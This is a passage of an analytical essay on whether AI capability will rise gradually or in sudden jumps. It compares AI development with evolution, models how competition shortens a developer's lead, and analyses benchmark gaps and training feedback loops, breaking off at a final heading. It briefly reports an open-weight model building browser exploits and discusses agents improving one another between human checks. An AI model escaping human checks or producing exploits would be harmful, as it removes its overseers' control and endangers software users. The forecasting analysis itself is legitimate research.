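Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, calls this process commercial evolution. In *The space of minds*, he writes that language models are shaped less by the survival of a tribe in the jungle than by solving the problem and getting the upvote. He links this to their uneven abilities, since a model that couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry" could still succeed commercially, whereas an animal that fails at an important task may die. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy also stresses that developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, which is quite unlike evolution.

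The premise that developers optimize for usefulness is therefore true of companies but only roughly true of training. Companies abandon models that nobody wants every few months. Between those decisions, training adjusts a model's parameters many thousands of times, always towards a substitute for usefulness. Shah has the companies in mind, while Ngo's doubts are mostly about training.

### How developers could miss a simple improvement

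Ngo's other question is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He put the chance at only 30%, partly because whole fields have ignored good ideas for years. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, many AI researchers dismissed the approach that now dominates the field. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers have humans as an example to copy, but he notes that they still understand little about how human intelligence works.

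He gives three reasons why AI might be more prone to sudden gains than other technologies. One is that AI depends on computing power, which grows quickly. The effect of a new method depends on whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, one can replace the other. An insight worth 100 units of computing power doubles the effective resources of a project that has 100 units, but adds only 1% to those of a project that has 10,000. Growth in computing power then smooths out the effects of new ideas.

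If they are complements, each makes the other more valuable. Suppose the ability of existing systems grows with the square root of their computing power, and researchers find a method that makes ability grow in direct proportion to computing power.

| Computing power | Ability with the old method | Ability with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |

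The later researchers find the method, the bigger the jump. An insight that doubled ability at every scale would cause the same proportional jump whenever researchers found it, so Ngo's worry applies most strongly to insights that change how well a system uses more computing power.

Ngo's best guess in 2020 was that AI developers had moved from substitutes for computing power to complements to it. They used to build knowledge about each task into their programs, which made up for slow computers, but had come to rely on general methods that do better as computers improve. He therefore thinks forecasters should compare AI with fields where an essential resource was getting exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing, rather than with technology in general.

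The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, shows why early discovery matters. Google researchers published it in 2017, when training runs were tiny by current standards, so its benefits came gradually as developers paid for larger runs. A comparable discovery in 2026 could be scaled up almost at once in existing data centres.

Ngo's next reason is that developers don't understand their models in detail. Their general ideas about what would improve a model are therefore only loosely connected to what makes it work, and they could overlook a simple improvement for years.

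His remaining reason is that developers may know which ability they want but be unable to describe it to the training procedure, perhaps because they lack good feedback or a suitable training environment. The system then ends up with different abilities from the ones its developers intended, which he calls capabilities misspecification. He thought developers might well build AGI by training on easily measured tasks and hoping that the skills carry over, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Natural selection produced nuclear physicists in much the same way, by selecting for other traits.

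Shah was not persuaded. He would expect continuous progress even if people were no better at optimizing than evolution, as long as they kept judging AI systems by how useful they were. He also found it odd to expect more jumps from people who understand less, since a deep insight can itself cause a jump, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo answered that an overhang can build up while researchers spend a long time looking in the wrong direction, and that finding the right idea then causes a jump.

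Nuclear weapons are a problem for Christiano's premise that processes improve gradually on whatever they optimize. Weapon makers had wanted more powerful explosives for centuries, yet the power of explosives still jumped in 1945. AI Impacts found that the features of products jumped far more often than measures close to their purpose, which supports the premise as a tendency. A constant target makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule one out.

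One commenter combined Ngo's two estimates. If Christiano needs the answer to both questions to be yes, and the answers are independent, the probability that he is right is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Ngo had become only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff, because he wasn't sure he had asked the right questions. Shah objected to one of them because, if a simple change could make chimpanzees far better at culture, that would also fit Yudkowsky's view that simple changes to AI could have huge effects. The two sides mostly disagree about whether developers would find such a change early, while its effects were still small.

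### An untargeted ability and a targeted one

In 2020 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to predict the next word, without training them specifically to do arithmetic, and then tested whether they could add. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit sums right and less than a tenth of the three-digit ones. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got nearly all the two-digit sums right and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

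Part of this jump comes from the scoring. Suppose a model has to get three digits right, and its chance of getting each one right rises from 45% to 93%. Its chance of getting all three right rises from about 9% (0.45³) to 80% (0.93³), so the score rises roughly ninefold while accuracy per digit only doubles. In 2023 the Stanford researchers Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, and found that GPT-3 then improved smoothly with size. But someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with two digits right out of three, so in practice the gain was still sudden.

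In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had targeted mathematical ability in a model called R1-Zero. It used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and rewarded the model for correct ones. During training, the share of problems the model solved from a difficult American school competition rose gradually from about 16% to more than 70%. Partway through, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it went back over its own reasoning, a habit DeepSeek had not rewarded.

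R1-Zero fits the premise that unoptimized measures jump more than optimized ones. A habit DeepSeek did not target appeared abruptly, while the targeted score climbed steadily. GPT-3's arithmetic fits too, though the two models are only loosely comparable. OpenAI tested a few models of widely different sizes, while DeepSeek measured one model many times, so GPT-3's curve was bound to look rougher.

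To users, however, a targeted ability can also seem to jump. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose model GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on the same competition, while o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems, solved 83%. The ability improved steadily during training, but the public saw one big improvement. This is also the closest AI has come to a change in selection pressure. Developers had long wanted models that were good at mathematics, but they had only recently found a way to train for it directly at scale, and a large gain followed.

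### When each comparison fits

The comparison with engineered technology fits best where developers can measure the ability people want and have been optimizing for it for years. Coding is now close to this, because tests can check much of the work and paying customers quickly notice faults in the rest. The evolution comparison fits better where a valuable ability has no good measure and arises as a by-product of training for something else. Long-term planning and judging which research ideas are worth pursuing are plausible examples, since a computer can't quickly check either. The evolution comparison also fits where developers find a way to train for a neglected ability after computing power has grown a great deal.

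Human culture is the closest analogy for agents that save notes or methods and reuse the ones that seem to work, with no fixed training target. This reuse could spread an ability that no developer planned. But each new method has to prove useful to someone before it spreads, so observers get more warning than they would of an ability hidden inside a model.

Usefulness should rise more smoothly than ability, for a reason Ngo gives against his own side. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, but people can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be useful. This help ends once an AI does the whole job, but Christiano expects that people will be contributing little by then and that removing them won't cause a jump in usefulness. Yudkowsky doubts that this describes how cars replaced horses or how Go programs came to play without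 people.

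## How many developers compete

A developer can want useful AI and still overlook a simple way to get it. Christiano relies on there being many developers, so that if one misses an improvement, another will soon find it. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a company without rivals that designs ever better products but has no sales department. When its chief executive opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. On Christiano's account, apes went without language and teaching much as this company went without a sales department. A company with rivals could not have gone without one for long, because a rival would have taken its customers.

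### Why a crowded field might progress smoothly

In his written exchanges with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Christiano argued that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it and try every approach they can see. He also argued that in fields with a lot of spending and large effects, most progress is gradual by most measures. He thought anyone who expects AI to be an exception should explain why, as people can for nuclear weapons.

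Competition could make progress gradual in two ways. Many developers working at once quickly find the easy improvements, and each one that remains takes a lot of work and adds only a little. Rival investors also have reason to fund a weaker system at half the price first, as Christiano argued in 2018.

Yudkowsky expects more good ideas to go unnoticed than Christiano does. In *Zero to One*, the investor Peter Thiel uses "secret" to mean something important that people could find out but few have. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano assumes a world with almost no secrets, where everyone can see the path to AGI and knows that it will be profitable. Yudkowsky cites poor preparation for Covid-19 and the mistakes of Japan's central bank as evidence that the real world is different. But governments and central banks don't lose customers when they overlook something, so these examples are weak evidence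 about companies competing for profit.

Christiano accepts that secrets exist but thinks they are rare, especially in competitive fields. The Wright brothers found one partly because few people were working on powered aeroplanes and there was little money in being first. But in late 2021 he put a 10–20% chance on the kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines.

### Where the field ends

Whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. In 1903 few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on balloons and airships. If a small group discovered a new method, "Technology X", and used it to leap to AGI, a defender of Christiano's view could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. If defenders can explain away any such outcome by redefining the field, the view does not predict much.

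Christiano replied that the same objection applies to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If small groups with unexpected methods often transformed such fields, there would be historical evidence of it, and he thinks they account for a minority of progress. He also thinks a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new method until it has caught up. In a large one, people invest heavily in it well before then, so observers see two smooth curves approaching each other. Another participant in the debate expected at least three years' warning that a new method was on course to reach transformative AI. Christiano allowed an exception for a large private project kept quiet for years, which can look like a jump to outsiders.

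His critic agreed that a new idea rarely causes an immediate jump, but argued that it changes the slope of the curve, so forecasters can't extend a trend past it. AI might also give less warning than other technologies. Software goes from idea to working version faster than hardware because computers and operating systems already handle most of the details, and a dangerous AI doesn't need the customers or polished interface that hold up many ordinary products. But new ideas can keep an old trend going. Another commenter noted that the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip came from a series of new techniques, each of which worked for a while and then ran out.

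Start-ups raise a similar problem, since small companies sometimes beat large ones that have far more money and staff. Christiano considers such cases rare and their share of total progress very small. A fair comparison also has to count the start-ups that fail. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while other companies earned 5%, large companies would clearly be missing something, but a 10% return could simply be the reward for taking more risk.

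Fields also differ in how much a small team can do. A handful of people can make a hit video game, while building a self-driving car takes billions of dollars. Training a leading AI model is now more like building the car, but the ideas behind it can still come from a few people, such as the eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper.

Christiano's critic also suggested that smooth progress might draw many developers to a field, rather than result from their competition. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts a lot of people because ordinary talent is enough to make progress, while a field with a few very large improvements does not. If so, today's large number of AI developers is evidence that progress is currently smooth, but it does not protect against a large jump later.

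### How far competition shortens a lead

Suppose *N* developers independently look for the same idea, and each needs 24 months on average to find it. Suppose also that a developer's chance of finding it in the next month does not depend on how long they have already searched, so the waiting times are exponential. The first developer then finds the idea after 24/*N* months on average. The other *N* − 1 are no closer to it than when they started, so the next one finds it 24/(*N* − 1) months later on average.

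| Developers | Average wait until someone finds the idea | Average gap before a rival finds it | Chance that the gap exceeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 61% |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 6 months | 14% |
| 13 | 1.8 months | 2 months | 0.2% |

Competition greatly shortens the leader's advantage, but it does not change how much the idea improves capability. If the idea makes a system ten times as capable, the field's best system becomes ten times as capable when the first developer uses it. With a million developers, the leader's average advantage would last about a minute, but the jump would be just as large.

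Competition can still smooth progress if it increases the number of ideas. Suppose a field finds *K* ideas of equal value in an average year, at random times. The number typically varies by about √*K* from year to year. With 4 ideas a year, it varies by about 2, or half of a normal year's progress. With 100 ideas, it varies by about 10, or a tenth. But this works only if no idea is worth much more than the rest. If one idea in a hundred is worth as much as the other 99 together, the year in which someone finds it will stand out however many people are searching. Christiano's critic expected roughly this kind of difference in value.

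The number of competitors alone cannot distinguish evolution from technology. Yudkowsky's example population has half a million individuals, far more than the number of companies in any industry, and each is born with new mutations. If only the number of competitors mattered, evolution should have progressed more smoothly than shipbuilding.

Sharing and foresight distinguish the processes better. Companies can learn from each other, while a useful mutation in early humans could not spread to chimpanzees. Even within a species, a mutation spreads only by descent, over hundreds of generations. Companies can also invest in an ability before it is useful, which natural selection cannot do. Human culture has always involved a good deal of sharing but, until recently, little deliberate investment in new methods, whereas AI development involves plenty of both.

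Sharing also breaks the model's assumption that developers search independently. After a discovery, sharing helps rivals catch up sooner, because they learn that the discovery is possible and often roughly how to make it. Before a discovery, it can lengthen the wait, because people who read the same papers tend to have the same hunches. In the extreme case, thirteen developers with identical beliefs search like one, and the average wait for the idea rises from 1.8 months to 24, which gives an overhang more time to build up. Much of the field's neglect of neural networks after *Perceptrons* was a shared mistake of this kind.

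### Rival discoveries in history

People have often made the same discovery separately. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including Newton's and Leibniz's independent development of calculus. They suggested that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the knowledge it depends on. The time between such discoveries varies widely. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted their telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Charles Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before Alfred Russel Wallace did, but kept the idea largely to himself.

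The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 shared discoveries and argued in 1961 that such discoveries are the norm in science. Many go unrecorded, because scientists who learn that someone has beaten them abandon the work. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's cases with a game of chance in which a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree, and some reach for the same one.

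| People who made the same discovery | Merton's cases | Apples that as many people reach for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is close except in the last row, where discoveries with many finders are more common than chance would produce, presumably because some discoveries are easier to make than others. Price's game also counts partly against Christiano, because nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, and doubling the number of people would leave about 135 untouched. A busy field can therefore produce many shared discoveries and still overlook a large share of what it could find. We can't tell from Merton's list or Ogburn and Thomas's how common shared discoveries are, because the researchers went looking for them.

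Research on companies suggests that more competition does not always bring more innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), the economist Philippe Aghion and four colleagues compared the profit margins and patents of 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They found an inverted U, with innovation highest in industries with moderate competition. In their explanation, evenly matched companies innovate to escape a price war, but a company that has fallen behind has less reason to catch up if competition would then wipe out its profits. Their model predicts that fierce competition tends to widen the gap between leaders and followers. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship in American data, so the shape of the curve may depend on the country.

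These studies measure how much companies innovate, not whether progress comes in jumps. They matter here because Christiano's argument assumes that followers keep trying. If Aghion and his colleagues are right, followers try hardest while they are close to the leader.

### The leading developers in 2026

The table shows how close AI developers are on Epoch AI's index, based on each one's best model by mid-August 2026. The last column converts each developer's gap from the best score into time, assuming 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score had been rising.

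| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

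Anthropic and OpenAI were level in the lead, and six other developers, three of them Chinese, were about half a year behind. Each score is uncertain by plus or minus two or three points, so the order of those six means little.

New methods spread at a similar pace. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than o1-preview. The waiting-time model gives an average gap of 3.4 months for eight independent developers, which is in the right range. But the later developers were not independent, because OpenAI had shown them that the method worked.

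Epoch AI's scores also show that the field's best score rises in smaller steps when more developers compete. A step occurs whenever a new model beats all earlier ones. The next table gives the largest step between OpenAI's release of o1 in December 2024 and mid-August 2026, and what it would have been if only some of the developers had existed.

| Developers counted | Largest single step, in points |
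|---|---|
| All | 3.2 |
| All except OpenAI | 6.1 |
| OpenAI alone | 4.8 |
| Anthropic alone | 7.5 |
| Google alone | 8.4 |
| Meta alone | 19.5 |

When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after its previous model on the index, its score rose by the equivalent of almost seventeen months of normal progress. The field's best score did not change, because other developers were already ahead. Rivals release models at different times, so one developer's releases fill the gaps between another's. Part of this smoothing effect is arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't account for rivals pushing each other to move faster or for what developers have built but not released.

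Large steps can still occur when many developers compete. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, five points above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That step is larger than any in the first row of the table. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by 17 November, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, and nobody could have copied it in eight days. OpenAI must have been working on its own version already, much as Gray was when Bell filed his patent. The waiting-time model predicts this pattern of a large step followed by a very short lead.

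Which company leads also depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics scale but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the two models the same overall score, though Astra wrote only about a third as much text per task as Fable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but thought it was bad at software engineering. A developer's lead in one field may therefore hide a deficit in another, which again raises the question of where to draw the boundary.

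### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download, so they show what followers can do without the leaders' permission. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. For each day, it measured the lag from the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's score has to be higher outright. Six months fits the 8-point gap better, since 8 points is almost seven months of progress at the usual rate.

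Even six months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

Other estimates of the Chinese lag range from four to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. In November, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that new tests by Artificial Analysis suggested a larger gap than people had estimated. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months, and names American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. Distillation is training a model on the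 outputs of a stronger one. If leading companies can stop distillation, followers lose one of the quickest ways to learn from them.

The lag is larger for some abilities than for others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that Moonshot described Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable, and that the index put it five points behind. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

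A model well behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It used published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Until recently, building such attacks took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading model.

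### Who has the computing power

Computing power is more concentrated than model ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so this sevenfold difference equals roughly two years of growth. Chinese models are less than a year behind American ones, so their developers must be making up for the shortage in other ways, such as better methods, learning from the leaders or renting chips abroad. These figures are based on where the chips are located, not which companies control them.

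Catching up also takes much less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released six and a half months earlier, is 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher. This is a problem for Christiano's half-price argument, which requires the cheaper version to come first, because here the expensive one did. Competition of this kind limits how long a lead lasts but does not guarantee that a weaker system arrives first.

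The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If some ability doubles every year, a developer four months behind the leader has about 79% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, a developer four months behind has about 6%. Rivals with similar abilities at today's pace could therefore end up with very different abilities in a fast takeoff, even if none of them falls more months behind.

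## How fast feedback arrives

The length of a feedback loop is the time between trying something and learning whether it worked. A four-month lead is worth more to a developer who can test an idea in a week than to one who needs a year. Loops also differ in how much information each cycle provides and in who, if anyone, acts on the result.

### One result per animal, once a generation

In natural selection, a cycle lasts a generation, and each animal yields a single result, the number of descendants it leaves. The survivors' genes make up the next generation without anyone acting on that result.

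Much of the result is noise. Breeders calculate how much of the parents' advantage reaches their offspring with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the individuals that breed and that of the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. Suppose the plants in a field average 100 cm, and a farmer keeps seed only from plants that average 110 cm. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation will average 103 cm. The other 7 cm of the parents' advantage came from good soil or luck, which their offspring do not inherit.

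Selection in the wild is often slower still. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2019) covers 45 years of births among red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. Females that gave birth earlier in the season had more offspring over their lives. The selection differential was 1.37 days and heritability was 0.17, so births should have become earlier by about a quarter of a day per generation, or 1.45 days over the whole study. The genetic change estimated from the deer's family records was about two days, though it could have been zero.

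Births actually moved forward by twelve days. Warmer autumns probably explain part of the difference, because individual deer respond to the weather within their own lives, but about five days remain unexplained. Among culled females, giving birth early brought no clear advantage, presumably because culling has little to do with calving dates and so exerts little selection on them.

### Limits on the speed of selection

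In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated how quickly selection can replace one gene variant with a better one throughout a population. He counted selective deaths, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the individual had carried the better variant. Offspring that are never born for the same reason count too. By his calculation, each replacement needs 20 to 30 times as many selective deaths as there are individuals in the population, almost regardless of how large the variant's advantage is. He assumed that at most about 10% of deaths could be selective, which would put replacements at least 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 generations apart on average.

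Warren Ewens objected in 1970 that Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every better variant at once, which probably does not exist. Using the best individual likely to exist, Ewens got a spacing of about 20 generations for variants with a 1% advantage. In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately based their calculations on the number of offspring a population can lose without shrinking. If each adult has *k* offspring that would survive without selection, and the better variant starts at a share *p* of the population, the minimum spacing is −ln(*p*) / ln(*k*). With *p* at one in 10,000 and *k* at 1.1, that is 97 generations.

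The table applies these figures to the human line, assuming 25 years per generation.

| Estimate | Generations between replacements | Replacements in 7 million years | Replacements in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane (1957) | 300 | 930 | 1 |
| Nei and Felsenstein (1971) | 97 | 2,900 | 4 |
| Ewens (1970) | 20 | 14,000 | 20 |

Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, tested the 10% assumption on data from 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight conditions. Between 8.5% and 95% of the deaths were selective. If half of deaths can be selective, *k* is 2 and the spacing falls to 13 generations. But thale cress produces far more offspring than people do, so the higher figures may not apply to humans. Matheson and colleagues conclude that no single formula gives a speed limit for every species.

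Selection also has trouble combining improvements. Two good mutations that arise in different individuals compete until recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes, puts both in one descendant. Weissman and Barton calculated in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012) that this competition limits replacements to roughly one per 200 generations on each centimorgan, a stretch of chromosome that recombination splits in about 1% of offspring. The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so the ceiling is around 17 replacements per generation, far above the other limits.

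How much information selection can add in a generation depends on how it acts. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that this amount is at most proportional to the population size times the variation in reproductive success. Selection comes closest to this bound when it acts weakly on many genes. If only the carriers of one new variant could breed, the variant would take over in a single generation, but selection would add almost no information about other genes.

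### Building, testing and Wright's law

Engineers can find out why a design failed and change several parts before the next test. How quickly they can repeat this depends mostly on what a test costs. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables. They built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 model wings in a few months, and flew a much better glider the next year.

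In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright measured the effect of such learning, reporting that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by the same fraction each time total output doubled. Wright's law extends this to costs in general. If the first unit costs $100 and costs fall 20% with each doubling, the second unit costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

Solar panels are a well-known example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while total capacity doubled about 21 times. The article says the price fell by 20% with each doubling, an average from many studies, but its own prices imply about 24%. At 20%, panels would still have cost about $1 per watt in 2019.

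Cheaper products also sell better, so falling prices might cause the extra production rather than result from it. The Second World War helps test this because the war, rather than price, determined how many weapons governments ordered. Costs fell faster as wartime output rose, and the decline slowed when the orders stopped. Even so, most technologies do not follow the law. Our World in Data names bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as exceptions.

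Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles, whereas forecasters usually assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two on 51 products and technologies and found that they usually forecast about equally well. This is because total output tends to grow at a steady rate. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 11% a year. If it starts doubling every year, costs fall by 20% a year, even though the saving per doubling hasn't changed.

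### Four loops in machine learning

The same kind of curve describes language models, whose errors fall by a roughly fixed fraction each time developers multiply the training data by a given factor. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, calls this Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft" (a token is a word or piece of a word). But developers learn through several feedback loops of very different lengths, and this curve covers only one.

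| Loop | Typical cycle | What it returns | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | Seconds | A direction of change for every parameter | The training procedure |
| Research experiment | Hours to weeks | Whether a method helps, usually at small scale | Researchers |
| Full training run | Weeks to months | How the finished model performs | Researchers and managers |
| Use by customers | Days to months after release | Faults and uses that nobody tested for | Product and research teams |

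Each training step adjusts the model after one batch of examples. At ten seconds a step, a 90-day run completes about 780,000 steps. The same number of human generations would take 19 million years. Each step also provides far more information than a count of descendants, though only about the errors it measures.

Most research computing goes into the experiment loop. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% in the year to mid-2025 and 22.6% in the year to September 2025. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected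 $9 billion in 2025.

More spending does not necessarily mean more cycles. If models become ten times larger and researchers still test ideas at the same fraction of full size, a budget ten times larger buys the same number of experiments. Some of the money also goes to things besides research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, but this spending includes running models for customers.

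Feedback from a full training run has been taking longer to arrive. Epoch AI found that the training runs of notable models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. It thinks runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and it expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027.

A simple calculation shows why the length of a run might be limited. Suppose the effective computing power a developer can buy quadruples every year, and a run keeps the hardware and methods it started with. A run of *T* years that must finish by a fixed date then does work proportional to *T* / 4^*T*, which is highest when *T* is about 0.72 years, or almost nine months. An eighteen-month run would do a quarter less work than a six-month run that finished on the same day, because it would have started a year earlier with a quarter of the effective computing power.

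Competition also shortens training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its earlier GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks the company probably chose not to spend longer on it because of market pressure.

Customers find rare faults that testers miss. In Novikov's model, a learner masters a situation by encountering it, so progress depends largely on how often different situations occur. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a tester who tries the system 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million uses by customers would produce about a hundred cases. The model leaves out generalization, where learning about one situation helps with another, so real systems should do somewhat better than it predicts.

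### How often new models appear

Developers release models more often than the length of a full training run would suggest, because they work on several at once and train existing models further. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the main releases of seven leading companies. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The investor Tunguz found no rise in the rate of releases after November 2025, so most of the speed-up may have come before then.

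Most releases don't advance the field much. Tunguz found that gains of three or more points in the best score on Artificial Analysis's index came about three and a half months apart. On Epoch AI's index, nine models set records between 31 March 2025 and 5 March 2026, an average of 42 days apart. The average gain was 2.4 points after the four shortest gaps and 1.1 points after the four longest. Longer gaps did not lead to bigger gains, partly because different companies set the records, although gains this small are within the scores' margin of error.

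### Change per cycle

A single company's releases show more clearly how a steady trend can look like a series of jumps. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a release that comes t months after the previous one multiplies the time horizon by 2^(t/3.6). The last column shows the gains over the same intervals if the doubling time is seven months.

| Months between releases | Gain if horizons double every 3.6 months | Gain if they double every 7 months |
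|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.5 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10.1 times | 3.3 times |

On the same underlying trend, a customer who sees a new model every six months will find each one about three times as capable as the last by this measure, while a customer who sees one every two months will notice modest improvements. Both series score zero on AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, because each release brings exactly the progress expected for the time since the last one.

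Reliability can make the change feel larger still. In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher pointed to reliability and falling error rates at each step of a task to explain why progress feels sudden. If a task has fifty steps and the chance of an error at each one falls from 2% to 1%, the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 36% to 61%.

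Shorter cycles also give people more chances to correct mistakes. If ability rises tenfold in a year, a developer who releases a model every two months can examine five intermediate models, while one who releases a model once a year has none to examine. But this helps only with faults that show up quickly. If a fault takes six months to appear and releases come every two months, three later models may already share it.

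### What would count as an instant for AI research

Yudkowsky has pointed out that the 10,000 years between the first farms and nuclear reactors are an instant on an evolutionary timescale. They are about 1/700 of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, became the dominant method in AI after 2012, and 1/700 of the time since then is about a week.

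The answer changes if the ratio counts cycles instead of time. Ten thousand years is about 400 human generations. Four hundred ten-second training steps take just over an hour, 400 week-long experiments run one after another take almost eight years, and 400 nine-month training runs would take 300 years. An "instant" for AI research could therefore last anywhere from about an hour to 300 years, depending on which cycle the forecaster treats as a generation.

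Yudkowsky's point is more useful as a comparison between the speeds of two processes. Culture changed people's lives so quickly that natural selection had time for only a handful of genetic replacements in response. By Pope's rough estimate, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. For a process in AI to be that much faster than week-long experiments, it would need a cycle of about six seconds. A training step takes roughly that long, but it is part of an experiment, and researchers see the experiment's result before deciding what to do next. A closer counterpart to culture would be AI agents that improve one another's methods many times between human checks.

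### Why speed does not settle the question

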